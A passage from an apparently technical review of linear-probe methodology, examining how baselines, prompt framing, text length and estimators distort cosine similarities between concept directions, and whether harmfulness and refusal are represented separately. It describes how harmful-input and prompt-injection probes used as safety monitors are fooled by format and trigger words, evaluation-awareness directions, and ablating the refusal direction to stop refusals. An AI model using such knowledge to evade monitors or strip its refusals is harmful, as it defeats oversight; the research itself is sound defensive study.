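Here c is the common offset, which might reflect emotional language or talk about people, and a and b are the parts specific to each concept. Suppose all three are perpendicular, with c of length 1 and a and b of length 0.5. Then r_A · r_B = 1, each direction has a squared length of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and the cosine is 1/1.25 = 0.8. A reader who saw only the 0.8 might conclude that harmfulness and toxicity are nearly the same, even though their specific parts are perpendicular.

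Subtracting the average of the two directions would leave (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2, which always have a cosine of −1, so the result would not show how similar the concepts are. With k perpendicular parts of equal length, subtracting their average gives a cosine of −1/(k − 1), which gets closer to the correct value of 0 as the number of concepts grows. It would be better to compare each concept with its own matched controls, which would contain the emotional language or the people but not the concept.

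The baseline can create similarity even when there is no signal at all. Suppose that the harmful, toxic and baseline sets are random samples of n prompts each from a single population. Each average then equals the population mean plus an error with an expected squared length of V/n, where V is the sum of the variances of all the activation entries. The two directions are

r_A = e_A − e₀  and  r_B = e_B − e₀

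The three errors are independent, so the expected dot product of the two directions comes only from the shared error e₀ and equals V/n. Each direction contains two errors, so its expected squared length is 2V/n. The ratio is 0.5, and the cosine will usually be close to 0.5 when activations vary in many directions.

A larger shared baseline reduces the expected cosine between the two directions. With n prompts in each concept set and m in the baseline, the expected cosine is n/(n + m), so a baseline ten times the size of each concept set reduces it to 0.09. Enlarging all three sets by the same factor leaves it unchanged, because the factor cancels. Splitting the baseline into separate halves, one for each direction, reduces it to zero.

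### The text around the examples

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much of a direction comes from the wording around the examples. The study used directions for evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation of being tested. Researchers commonly find such a direction by taking the average activation on prompts that announce a test and subtracting the average on prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël wrote six announcements of a test, including one about human supervisors watching the session, and six descriptions of ordinary use, including a private everyday chat. Pairing each announcement with each description gave 36 pairs of framings around identical task text. Noël built a direction from each pair in ten models from four families.

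Two directions from the same pair of framings, each built on a different half of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of only 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees, although all 36 were meant to represent the same concept. Noël had averaged activations over all the tokens, so the framing's own words might have dominated the result. But using only the last token gave almost the same contrast, with a cosine of 0.9835 within pairs and an average of 0.3520 between them.

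According to Noël, 27.3% of the variance in the directions was common to all the framings, 39.9% came from the test framing and 31.5% from the ordinary-use framing. These shares imply a cosine of about 0.27 for two directions with no framing in common, and more than double that, about 0.59 (0.273 + 0.315), for two that share the ordinary-use framing, which is the baseline. The implied average over all pairs is 0.375, in line with the measured average.

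The framing also changed the conclusions about the models. Noël scored each direction by how far its AUROC departed from 0.5 on a separate set of 400 prompts, at the layer where the departure was largest. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between this score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the framings. Replacing the private chat with an agent midway through a job, while keeping the same test framing, moved the correlation from −0.82 to +0.94. Correlations over four models are usually noisy, but Noël computed each framing pair's trend on separate halves of the scoring prompts. The trends in the two halves correlated at 0.776, so the framings produced much of the difference.

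In multitrait-multimethod terms, the framing is a method, and here it affects the scores far more than the choice of model does. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Noël estimated the reliability of a ranking from one framing pair at 0.018. Unlimited scoring prompts would raise this only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. These estimates come from only four models. In two further model families, the estimates ranged up to 0.263, still far below the conventional standard of 0.80.

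Noël crossed framings only for evaluation awareness, so refusal directions may be more or less sensitive to framing, but the risk is similar. Two teams' "refusal" directions could barely agree because their prompts use different wrappers, and one team's "refusal" and "toxicity" directions could agree because the prompts for both share a wrapper.

### Layer, read position, estimator and length

Researchers sometimes take each concept's direction from the layer where its probe works best. If that is layer 12 for harmfulness and layer 20 for refusal, the cosine between the two directions has no clear meaning. Yao and colleagues note that activations at different layers have the same number of entries but need not share a coordinate system. The cosine could be low because the same information is encoded along different directions at the two layers, even if the model doesn't distinguish harmfulness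 from refusal.

The token position where a probe reads activations matters similarly. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a probe at the last token of the prompt worked best in the middle to late layers of five models. In a sixth, Nemotron3-49B, it separated tests from ordinary use only in the first few layers and was near chance in the rest, so the researchers also averaged its scores over all tokens. The cosine similarity between two probe directions mostly reflects noise if one probe is near chance at the position and layer being compared. If two probes read just before the reply, their directions may look alike because both pick up whether the model is about to refuse.

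The estimator can change even the sign of a cosine. A difference of means ignores how widely activations vary within each class. The Fisher discriminant corrects for this by computing

w = S⁻¹r

where r is the difference of means and S is the covariance matrix within the classes. Suppose that two concepts have differences of means (3, 1) and (3, −1), and that the entries are uncorrelated within classes, with variances of 9 and 1. The cosine between the differences of means is 0.8. The Fisher directions are (1/3, 1) and (1/3, −1), with a cosine of −0.8. Within the classes, scores along the differences of means correlate at 0.98, and scores along the Fisher directions at 0. All four numbers describe the same data.

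Adding a constant λ to the diagonal of S moves the direction from the Fisher discriminant at λ = 0 towards the difference of means as λ grows. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) calls these two extremes the probe end and the mean-difference end. Logistic regression, the usual method for training a probe, finds the Fisher direction under ideal conditions. When there are fewer examples than activation entries, it can instead approach a third solution that depends mainly on the examples closest to the boundary between the classes. Two papers may therefore report different cosines for the same pair of concepts only because they used different estimators.

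Any attribute that distinguishes both concept sets from their baselines can also make the directions more similar. Text length is a common example. Noël reports that length alone separates the harmful and harmless instructions Arditi and colleagues used to find their refusal direction with an AUROC of 0.799. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular components of magnitude 1, and each direction also has a component of 0.5 along a "long text" direction perpendicular to both. The cosine between the two directions is then 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. If one concept set has longer texts than its baseline and the other has shorter texts, the cosine is −0.2. An angry tone would also make the directions more similar if it were more common in both concept sets than in their baselines.

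Text length has already confounded research on text embeddings. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) examined whether online writing is becoming more uniform. In three of four groups of writers, slow trends in text similarity and text length had correlations of 0.79 to 0.98, but in the fourth the correlation was only 0.09. Accounting for length directly worked better than removing particular directions from the embeddings. The equivalent for probes would be to match the concept and baseline texts on length before computing any direction.

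### Unreliable directions

Noise has the opposite effect to most of these problems, since it lowers cosines just as it lowers correlations. Suppose that a researcher's estimate of a direction is the true direction, with length 1, plus a random error with squared length v. Two independent rebuilds share the true part but not the errors, so their cosine is about 1/(1 + v), which serves as the direction's reliability. For two different concepts, the errors also lengthen the estimates without adding to their product, so

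observed cosine = true cosine × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

This correction has the same form as the one for correlations. If rebuilds of each direction have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, the correction raises an observed cosine of 0.56 between the two directions to 0.56/0.8 = 0.70. Even two estimates of the same concept would have an observed cosine of only 0.8.

Like the correction for correlations, the formula assumes independent errors, but two directions computed with the same baseline share some of their error. With a reliability of 0.8, v is 0.25. If the three sets are the same size, half of that error comes from the baseline and appears in both directions. The observed cosine is then (true cosine + 0.125)/1.25, so an observed cosine of 0.56 corresponds to a true cosine of 0.575, not the 0.70 that the formula gives.

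Rebuilding a direction to check it also requires independent data. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six kinds of moral content, each on 32 pairs of sentences, in models with 2,048 or more activation entries. To check each direction, Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probe on 200 random resamples of its 32 pairs and required an average cosine above 0.8 with the original. This is better than no check, but the resamples reuse the original data. For a difference of means with no signal, the average cosine would still be about 0.71, and an average of 0.8 would correspond to a reliability of only about 0.44. The figures for trained probes will differ, but the same problem arises.

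In a stronger test, refusal directions built from different prompts were very similar. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, wrote five sets of prompts, each with 11 safe and 11 unsafe requests, and built a direction from each set in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of the input. Over layers 22 to 30, the ten pairs of directions had an average cosine of 0.939, with a range of 0.888 to 0.974. If two directions were both this reliable, correcting for unreliability would raise an observed cosine of 0.56 only to 0.60.

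This result covers one model, and Huang and colleagues changed the requests, whereas Noël changed the framing around them. The result also doesn't settle whether the direction measures refusal or harmfulness, since the direction is again a difference between unsafe and safe requests, and the researchers do not assume that it separates refusal from harmfulness.

### What to compare a cosine with

The cosine between independent rebuilds of the same direction sets a practical upper limit on the cosine between two directions for the same concept. If rebuilds of a harmfulness direction and rebuilds of a refusal direction each agree at 0.6, a cosine of 0.6 between harmfulness and refusal is as high as it could be for a single concept. If the rebuilds agreed at 0.939, a cosine of 0.6 between harmfulness and refusal would be good evidence that the directions differ, though the difference could still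 come from wording or another nuisance attribute. The rebuilds should vary whatever the conclusion is meant to hold across, such as the framing, the source of the prompts or the read position.

Papers often use random directions as a lower limit. Golechha and colleagues explain that the cosine of two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For the smaller model that Zhu and colleagues tested, d is 2,048 and the standard deviation is 0.022, so their average cosine of 0.13 is about six standard deviations from zero. But this limit is usually too low for ordinary cosines. If almost all the variance in the activations were spread evenly across 100 directions, the cosine of two directions estimated from pure noise would have a standard deviation of 0.1, however many dimensions the activations had.

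Shuffling the labels gives a more realistic limit. The researcher reassigns the labels "harmful", "toxic" and "baseline" at random among the prompts, keeping each group's size fixed, then rebuilds both directions and computes their cosine. Repeating this a few hundred times shows which cosines arise by chance with these activations and this design. If the three groups are the same size and the directions share a baseline, the values should centre near 0.5, so an observed cosine of 0.56 may mean very little.

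Noël rebuilt published directions for evaluation awareness in four models using shuffled labels, and these meaningless directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. A classifier that only counted words separated the scoring prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, which helps explain why so many directions did well. In a wider comparison that included refusal, only 3 of 11 combinations of model and concept exceeded the shuffled directions by two standard deviations, although the refusal scores were already so close to the maximum that there was little room to exceed them. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) builds such a control into its measure by subtracting the score of a probe trained on random labels from that of the real probe.

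Shuffling cannot detect a common offset, though, because it removes the offset along with the concepts. A researcher can test for one by building directions for unrelated concepts in the same way. Reblitz-Richardson did this for the six moral probes, which had an average cosine of 0.26, while matched probes for non-moral concepts averaged 0.013. Comparison with neutral sentences therefore does not by itself explain the similarity among the moral probes, though Reblitz-Richardson notes that it might reflect emotional content in general. But if a harmfulness direction has a cosine of 0.5 with a cooking direction built against the same baseline, then a cosine of 0.56 with refusal is no reason to think harmfulness and refusal are the same.

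## Can an accurate probe measure the wrong concept?

A probe's accuracy in predicting the labels of new examples can be weak evidence that it measures its concept, although this is the evidence usually given. Harmfulness and refusal provide an example.

### Four groups of prompts

Suppose a developer collects 100 prompts and records which ones the model refuses.

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
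| Harmful | 45 | 5 |
| Harmless | 5 | 45 |

Suppose also that a probe measures harmfulness perfectly, giving every harmful prompt a score of 1 and every harmless one a score of 0. Its AUROC for *refusal* is the probability that it scores a random refused prompt above a random answered one, counting ties as half. With probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the refused prompt is harmful and the answered one is harmless, so the probe ranks them correctly. With probability 0.18, both are harmful or both are harmless, so they tie. The AUROC is 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.9, high enough for someone to present the harmfulness probe as a good refusal probe.

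With 25 prompts in each cell, the same calculation gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which is chance. Only the mix of prompts has changed. In sets like these, where half the prompts are harmful and the model refuses half, a score that perfectly predicts one label has an AUROC for the other equal to the share of prompts on which the labels agree.

On the ten prompts where the labels disagree, the probe scores every answered prompt higher than every refused one, so its AUROC for refusal is 0. These prompts are too few to lower the AUROC much on the full set of 100.

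### A perfect AUROC does not rule out contamination

The developer might still hope that an AUROC of 1 would show that a probe measures only its own concept. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short proof that it does not. Let T be 1 if an example has the target concept and 0 otherwise, and let N be the same for a nuisance attribute. Consider the score

s = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1

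Every example with the target scores at least 1, and every example without it scores at most α, which is less than 1. The AUROC is therefore 1, the same as for T alone, but the score also changes whenever N does.

If T is harmfulness, N is refusal and α is 0.5, harmful prompts score 1.5 when refused and 1 when answered, while harmless prompts score 0.5 when refused and 0 when answered. A threshold of 0.75 would separate harmful from harmless prompts perfectly. If the developer raised it to 1.2 to guard against false alarms, the monitor would miss every harmful prompt that the model answers.

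A score can depend more on the nuisance than on the target and still have a high AUROC. With α = 1.5, harmless prompts that the model refuses score 1.5, while harmful prompts that it answers score 1. In the set of 100 prompts, this puts only 25 of the 2,500 harmful–harmless pairs in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.99.

Training can produce such a mixture even when the target concept alone is enough to separate the classes. Suppose activations have one entry for the concept and one for the nuisance attribute. The positive examples are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negative ones are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first entry separates the classes perfectly, with a distance of 1 between the boundary and the nearest examples. Weighting both entries equally also separates them perfectly, but increases that distance to √2, or about 1.41. A probe trained to maximise the distance will therefore use the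 nuisance entry, even though this doesn't improve its accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this happens whenever the nuisance entries can separate the examples closest to the boundary. Logistic regression also approaches the direction that maximises the distance if it trains for long enough on separable data.

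*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) assigned each word a random label, which a probe could learn only by memorising the words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the network was better at memorising, its almost identical accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence of what the activations contain.

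A probe can detect a concept fairly accurately by relying on correlated attributes. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes on an image model to detect 148 kinds of object, such as horses. For each object, they then trained a second probe whose "positive" examples were images that the first had wrongly flagged. Although the second probes were trained without any labelled examples of their object, they detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The directions of the two probes for each object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62.

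### Editing only the nuisance attribute

Klein measured how much this matters in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of four pairs of target and nuisance attributes, Klein edited texts to change the nuisance attribute but not the target.

| Texts | Target | Nuisance attribute | Edits that passed checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | opinion of the service | opinion of the food | 41% of 210 |
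| Short biographies | surgeon or nurse | gender | 93% of 1,561 |
| Amazon reviews | negative opinion | negation, such as "not" | 58% of 1,427 |
| Amazon reviews | negative opinion | the writer's use of "I", "my" and so on | 68% of 1,083 |

People had edited the restaurant reviews for an earlier dataset. A language model made the other edits, swapping pronouns, gendered nouns and first names in biographies and replacing phrases in other reviews, such as "doesn't work" with "fails". Two language-model judges then compared the texts in each pair without knowing which was the edit or what was supposed to change. Klein kept an edit only if both judged that the target was the same and found no other major change of meaning or loss of fluency. Both also had to see a change in the nuisance, except in the Amazon reviews, where Klein checked this with a word list.

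Klein tested the judges by planting errors in edits they had already accepted. The judges accepted none of the biographies with a changed occupation, but 18% of those with mixed gender cues. The study also included placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, to measure how much a score changes when the wording changes but the occupation and gender do not.

For each model and setting, Klein trained 70 standard probes, combining seven layers with different versions of three methods: difference of means, logistic regression and partial least squares, which builds a score from a few directions that vary strongly with the labels. Each training sample had 2,000 texts, and the target and nuisance labels agreed in 50%, 70% or 90% of them. Besides the ordinary AUROC, the study used three measures of contamination.

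*Leakage* is how well the score predicts the nuisance attribute when the target is held fixed:

leakage = ½ (|AUROC for N where T = 1, minus 0.5| + |AUROC for N where T = 0, minus 0.5|)

*Conflict AUROC* is the AUROC for T among only the examples where T ≠ N, like the ten prompts in the first table.

*Counterfactual sensitivity* measures the response to the edits:

sensitivity = (average change in s when an edit flips only N) / (average s where T = 1 − average s where T = 0)

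The change is positive if the score moves in the direction of the correlation in the training data. A sensitivity of 0 means no net shift, and 1 means the edit moves the score as far as changing the target class would.

For s = T + 0.5N, the leakage is 0.5, the conflict AUROC is 1 and the sensitivity is 0.5. For s = T + 1.5N, the values are 0.5, 0 and 1.5. Leakage depends only on rankings, so it is at its maximum for both scores, and the other measures are needed to tell the mild contamination from the severe. Conflict AUROC can also be perfect for a score that contains only the nuisance, such as −N, so Klein treats this measure as a stress test and not as proof of validity.

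### Equally accurate probes, different contamination

The clearest result came from the biographies, where the occupation and gender labels agreed 90% of the time in training. This is close to the real data, where 85% of surgeons are men and 91% of nurses are women. The best occupation probe on Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.998, and 65 of the 70 probes were statistically equivalent to it within a margin of 0.01. But when an edit changed only the person's gender, these 65 probes' scores moved by 0.09 to 0.42 of the gap between surgeons and nurses. Placebo edits typically moved the scores by only 0.01 to 0.06 across the four settings.

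The shifts were larger for the restaurant reviews. Among the nine Qwen probes equivalent to the best, rewriting what a review said about the food moved the "service" score by 0.54 to 0.83 of the gap between good and bad service. All of the most accurate probes also responded fully or almost fully to edits that changed the opinion of the service, with shifts of 0.84 to 1.19. Their convergent evidence was therefore good but their discriminant evidence was poor, a combination that Campbell and Fiske designed their matrix to reveal.

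Choosing the most accurate probe does not reliably avoid the problem. The rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 for restaurant reviews, where more accurate probes tended to be less contaminated, to +0.38 for biographies, where they tended to be more contaminated. Both of these results were on Gemma.

The training sample mattered more than how the attributes are related in ordinary text. When Klein made each attribute agree with the sentiment label 90% of the time, the probes' median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for references to the writer and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. If the probes had absorbed natural associations, they should have been more sensitive to negation, which appears in 64% of negative Amazon reviews and 30% of positive ones, while references to the writer are about equally common in both.

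When the labels in the training data were uncorrelated, the average shift for the most accurate probes stayed within 0.08 of zero on the biographies and both Amazon settings, but reached 0.28 on the restaurant reviews with Qwen. Individual reviews there typically moved up or down by 0.25, although the median net shift was 0.07. Klein attributes part of this to the activations, in which the directions for service and food had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83. Balanced training data may therefore not be enough to separate sibling constructs.

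The study covers only linear probes in models of 7 and 9 billion parameters. Each test checks for a single nuisance variable, so an occupation probe that ignored gender could still respond to text length. Because the edits change the input, they show which features of the text affect a probe's score, but not how the model uses that information. Klein also did not test refusal, which would be harder to edit because it is a property of the model's reply. The closest equivalent would be rewording a request to change whether the model refuses it without changing how harmful it is.

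### Toxicity and mentions of social groups

Klein also tested probes on Civil Comments, with toxicity as the target and mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance. When the two labels agreed 90% of the time in training, the most accurate probes had conflict AUROCs of 0.35 to 0.41 on Qwen and 0.29 to 0.43 on Gemma. In most comparisons, they scored a harmless comment that mentioned one of these groups as more toxic than a toxic comment that mentioned neither.

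The swaps in this test replaced terms for Muslims or LGBTQ people with terms for Christians or straight people, or replaced "Christian" with "Muslim". They moved the score by 0.24 to 0.45 of the class gap on Qwen and 0.30 to 0.50 on Gemma. But both judges accepted only 13% of the 762 swaps in the first direction and 29% of the 400 in the second. Changing the group often changes the claim, as in a comment about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple. The conflict AUROCs are stronger evidence because they are computed on unedited comments.

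Klein created the 90% agreement by resampling the comments, so it may not match the correlation in the original data. At 70% agreement, the sensitivity fell to between 0.09 and 0.19. With uncorrelated labels, it was at most 0.08, and the conflict AUROCs rose above 0.8. The test shows that a toxicity probe can end up mainly detecting group mentions, but it doesn't show that this happens to probes trained on a typical sample of comments.

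### Erasing the nuisance or choosing a different probe

A developer who has labels for the nuisance attribute can try to remove it before training. Klein computed two directions from the training data:

n₁ = (average h where T = 1 and N = 1) − (average h where T = 1 and N = 0)

n₀ = (average h where T = 0 and N = 1) − (average h where T = 0 and N = 0)

Each direction comes from comparing examples with the same target value, to keep the target itself out of the direction. Klein removed both directions from the activations and trained a logistic regression on what remained. On Qwen, this reduced the occupation probe's gender sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.07 with almost no loss of AUROC.

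Another option is to train many probes and choose the one with the highest conflict AUROC on a development set, instead of the highest ordinary AUROC. This needs nuisance labels but no edited texts. The table gives the resulting sensitivities on Qwen, with the change in AUROC in brackets.

| Target and nuisance | Chosen by ordinary AUROC | Chosen by conflict AUROC | Same, with erased probes included |
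|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.69 | 0.54 (−0.012) | 0.34 (−0.007) |
| Occupation, gender | 0.22 | 0.13 (−0.001) | 0.03 (−0.002) |
| Sentiment, negation | 0.04 | 0.04 (0.000) | 0.00 (0.000) |
| Sentiment, references to the writer | 0.17 | 0.11 (−0.002) | 0.07 (−0.002) |
| Toxicity, group mentions | 0.43 | 0.33 (−0.018) | 0.15 (−0.034) |

Selection alone helped moderately, and erasure helped more. The probes' scores dropped only slightly except for toxicity, where some of the drop is unavoidable. If group mentions predict the toxicity labels in the test data, a probe that stops using them will score lower on that data even if it has become a better measure of toxicity. Most of these probes averaged activations over all the tokens. When Klein used only the last token, selecting by conflict AUROC cut the toxicity probe's sensitivity from 0.67 to 0.09 but also lowered its AUROC by 0.156.

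Erasing an attribute can also remove useful information. Kumar and colleagues studied an older method that repeatedly trains a probe for the unwanted attribute and removes the probe's direction. If a gender probe has also learned to use information about profession, removing its direction takes away some of that information too. They proved that enough repetitions can destroy all the information in the activations. In their experiments, the method removed more useful information as the correlation between the two attributes increased, until the main classifier did no better than chance.

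### Trigger words and instruction format

Many nuisance attributes may affect a harmful-input probe at once, and developers seldom have labels for them. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%.

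Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased prompts from two of the datasets so that they did not resemble malicious instructions, the rate fell to between 0% and about 17%. This is good evidence that the probes relied on instruction format. They also relied on trigger words, since they flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark that includes questions such as how to kill a Python process. The probes in Doda (2026), *Before the Last Token*, caught about 95% of plainly harmful requests but also flagged 23% to 36% of safe XSTest prompts.

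The activations may still contain information about harmfulness despite these failures. The ordinary prompts in the training data differed from the malicious ones in form as well as content, so the probes could separate them by form alone. Wang and colleagues argue that the models understand harmfulness, since the models classified prompts with at least 96.5% accuracy when asked directly. But that test used the original prompts, not the cleaned ones, so trigger words could have helped the models too.

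Better training data produces probes that use more than the words in a prompt. *XSTest* pairs safe questions with unsafe ones, such as how to kill a person, that contain the same alarming words. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes trained on these prompts reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on types of prompt left out of training, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.728. The probes' lead was smaller on another benchmark, OR-Bench, where they reached 0.669 to 0.840 and the classifier reached 0.640. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts.

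*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) found a larger advantage for activations when predicting whether a safety classifier's verdict agreed with the deployer's policy. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, probes caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items the classifier missed. A control using only words and character sequences caught 7% to 56%, trailing the probes by at least 21.6 percentage points in every combination. This does not contradict the findings about harmful-input probes, because those probes predict a different target.

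Relying on words is less clearly an error for toxicity. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traced a toxicity probe's score in Gemma-2-2B back through an approximation of the model built from components that are each active on few inputs. Two components in the first layer carried most of the signal. One responded to insults about people's intelligence or sanity, and the other to strong swear words and slurs. Such words often make a comment toxic, but a probe that depends on them could also flag a harassment report that quotes the abuse.

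Better performance on new datasets also doesn't show that a probe measures harmfulness. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added an instruction after each prompt asking the model to classify it, then took the activation at the end of the instruction. For a Llama model, the average AUROC on unseen datasets rose by 3.8 percentage points when the instruction asked for "malicious" or "benign", and by 3.6 when it asked for "A" or "B" without explaining the letters. The classification format therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and David and Fomin do not claim that the probe measures true harmfulness.

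Matched controls are a more direct remedy. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that standard probes for whether a model is being tested misclassified over 94% of ordinary-use prompts written in a benchmark's format. Probes trained on pairs that separated format from context learned to distinguish tests from ordinary use.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) tested this remedy on six models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. The probes were meant to detect instructions that an attacker has hidden in text an AI agent reads, such as an email. In the standard evaluation, a classifier that used only text lengths and position in the conversation reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98. Standard probes flagged a median of 80% of otherwise identical conversations without the attack, and 98% of harmless notices formatted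 like attacks. Adding such cases to the training data cut these rates to 17% and 11%, while the probes still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In applications absent from the training data, false alarms stayed low, but at the default threshold the new probes caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probes.

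## Are harmfulness and refusal represented separately?

### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at every token of the marker between the instruction and the reply. From these candidate directions, they kept the one that best removed refusal when ablated and caused it when used for steering, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour as little as possible.

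The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions, and ablating the chosen direction at every layer and token prevented most of these refusals. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, when asked for the health benefits of yoga, a steered Gemma model refused and wrote that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

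It was easy to interpret the direction as representing harmfulness, both because of replies like this and because the researchers computed every candidate direction from harmful and harmless instructions. They used refusal only to choose among the candidates.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models have a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. They noted that other researchers had often assumed the refusal direction also represented harmfulness, and had used it to predict whether a request was harmful. Refusal itself may not be a single concept, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports different directions for different categories of refusal.

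### Two read positions

Zhao and colleagues observed that models refused far fewer harmful requests when the marker after the request was missing. This suggested that refusal forms partly at the marker's tokens, after the model has processed the whole request. So they compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token before the reply.

They sorted requests into four groups, according to whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. From the two ordinary groups, they computed a score for any activation h:

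s = cos(h, average of refused harmful requests) − cos(h, average of answered harmless requests)

The two unusual groups, harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused, show whether s tracks harmfulness or refusal. If s tracks harmfulness, it should be high for the harmful requests and low for the harmless ones. If it tracks refusal, the reverse should be true.

Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness pattern at the end of the request and the refusal pattern just before the reply. Some adversarial prompts also lowered one reading but not the other. When the researchers trained models to accept harmful requests, the harmfulness reading hardly changed. Their project page reports that the refusal reading hardly changed either, which casts doubt on the label "refusal", because the training had reversed the models' actual refusals.

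The researchers' blog post, also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, gives another explanation for the clusters. A model that mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one will probably answer it. The activation just before the reply would then be close to those for harmless requests, even if that position encoded only harmfulness. The post also covers neighbouring tokens, but the last token of the request was the only one tested at which both unusual groups clustered by harmfulness in every model.

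### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction just before the reply. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either direction still made the models refuse harmless requests. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) points out that a low cosine similarity does not make two directions independent under intervention.

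Ordinary steering therefore cannot tell the two apart, so Zhao and colleagues put the request inside a question. The prompt stated what the user wanted to do, asked whether this could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmful request should now get an affirmative answer and a harmless one a negative answer. Their slides give these examples:

| Request in the question | Answer without steering | Change to the harmfulness direction | Change to the refusal direction |
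|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Added: Certainly | Added: No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Subtracted: No | Added: No |

This is the strongest part of the study, because two directions that had the same effect in ordinary steering had different effects here. If they were one direction, adding either to the cake question should have changed the answer in the same way. Unlike a cosine, this result does not depend on the choice of geometry.

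The bomb example is better evidence of what the refusal direction does than the cake example. The model already answers "No" about the cake, so the refusal direction might make "No" more likely or might have no effect. In the bomb example, adding the refusal direction changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No", whereas a direction for harmfulness should have made "Certainly" more likely.

A reader of the post objected that "refusal rate" in this experiment meant the rate of answering "No", whereas a real refusal would decline to answer the question. Zhao confirmed this and explained that the name "refusal" mainly describes the direction's effect, which is to produce words that mean refusal, and that this may be shallower than a true refusal. Zhao expected that without the instruction to choose between "Certainly" and "No", the model would sometimes decline to answer and sometimes give answers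 similar to "No".

Even if the refusal direction only makes words like "Sorry" and "No" more likely, it still differs from a direction that changes the model's answer about harm. But the name "refusal" would fit it less well, since it would be a poor measure of refusal in a model that declines requests politely without those words.

### The problem with using different positions

Zhao and colleagues measure harmfulness at the last token of the request and refusal at the last token before the reply. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *HARC* that the two directions come from the same harmful and harmless prompts, and only the position differs. The cosine of 0.1 could therefore reflect the change of position rather than a difference between the concepts. The last token of the request might be a question mark or an ordinary word, whereas the last token before the reply is always the same.

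The reply inversion task avoids part of this problem by comparing the directions' effects instead of the angles between them. But it doesn't show whether the effects differ because of the concept or because of the position where each direction was read. A direction built from refused and answered requests, but read at the end of the request, might also change "No" to "Certainly".

Chua and colleagues added measurements from the reply, using the average activation over its first 32 tokens:

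harmfulness in the reply = average of harmful replies − average of benign replies

refusal in the reply = average of refusals − average of harmful replies

They ablated the refusal direction to get harmful replies. The design measures two concepts, each before and during the reply, so it is close to a two-by-two multitrait-multimethod matrix. It isn't quite one because the two measurements before the reply still use different tokens.

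Chua and colleagues report that the four directions in Llama-3.1-8B share a single axis at layer 12. By layer 27, they report, directions for the same concept are still aligned, but those for different concepts are nearly perpendicular. "A single axis" and "nearly perpendicular" are both somewhat too strong for the two directions in the reply, because their cosine is 0.45 at layer 12 (about 63 degrees) and 0.27 at layer 27 (about 74 degrees).

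The results for Qwen2.5-7B are less favourable:

| Pair of directions in Qwen2.5-7B | Cosine at layer 12 | Cosine at layer 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness before the reply and harmfulness in the reply | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Refusal before the reply and refusal in the reply | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Harmfulness in the reply and refusal in the reply | 0.42 | 0.69 |

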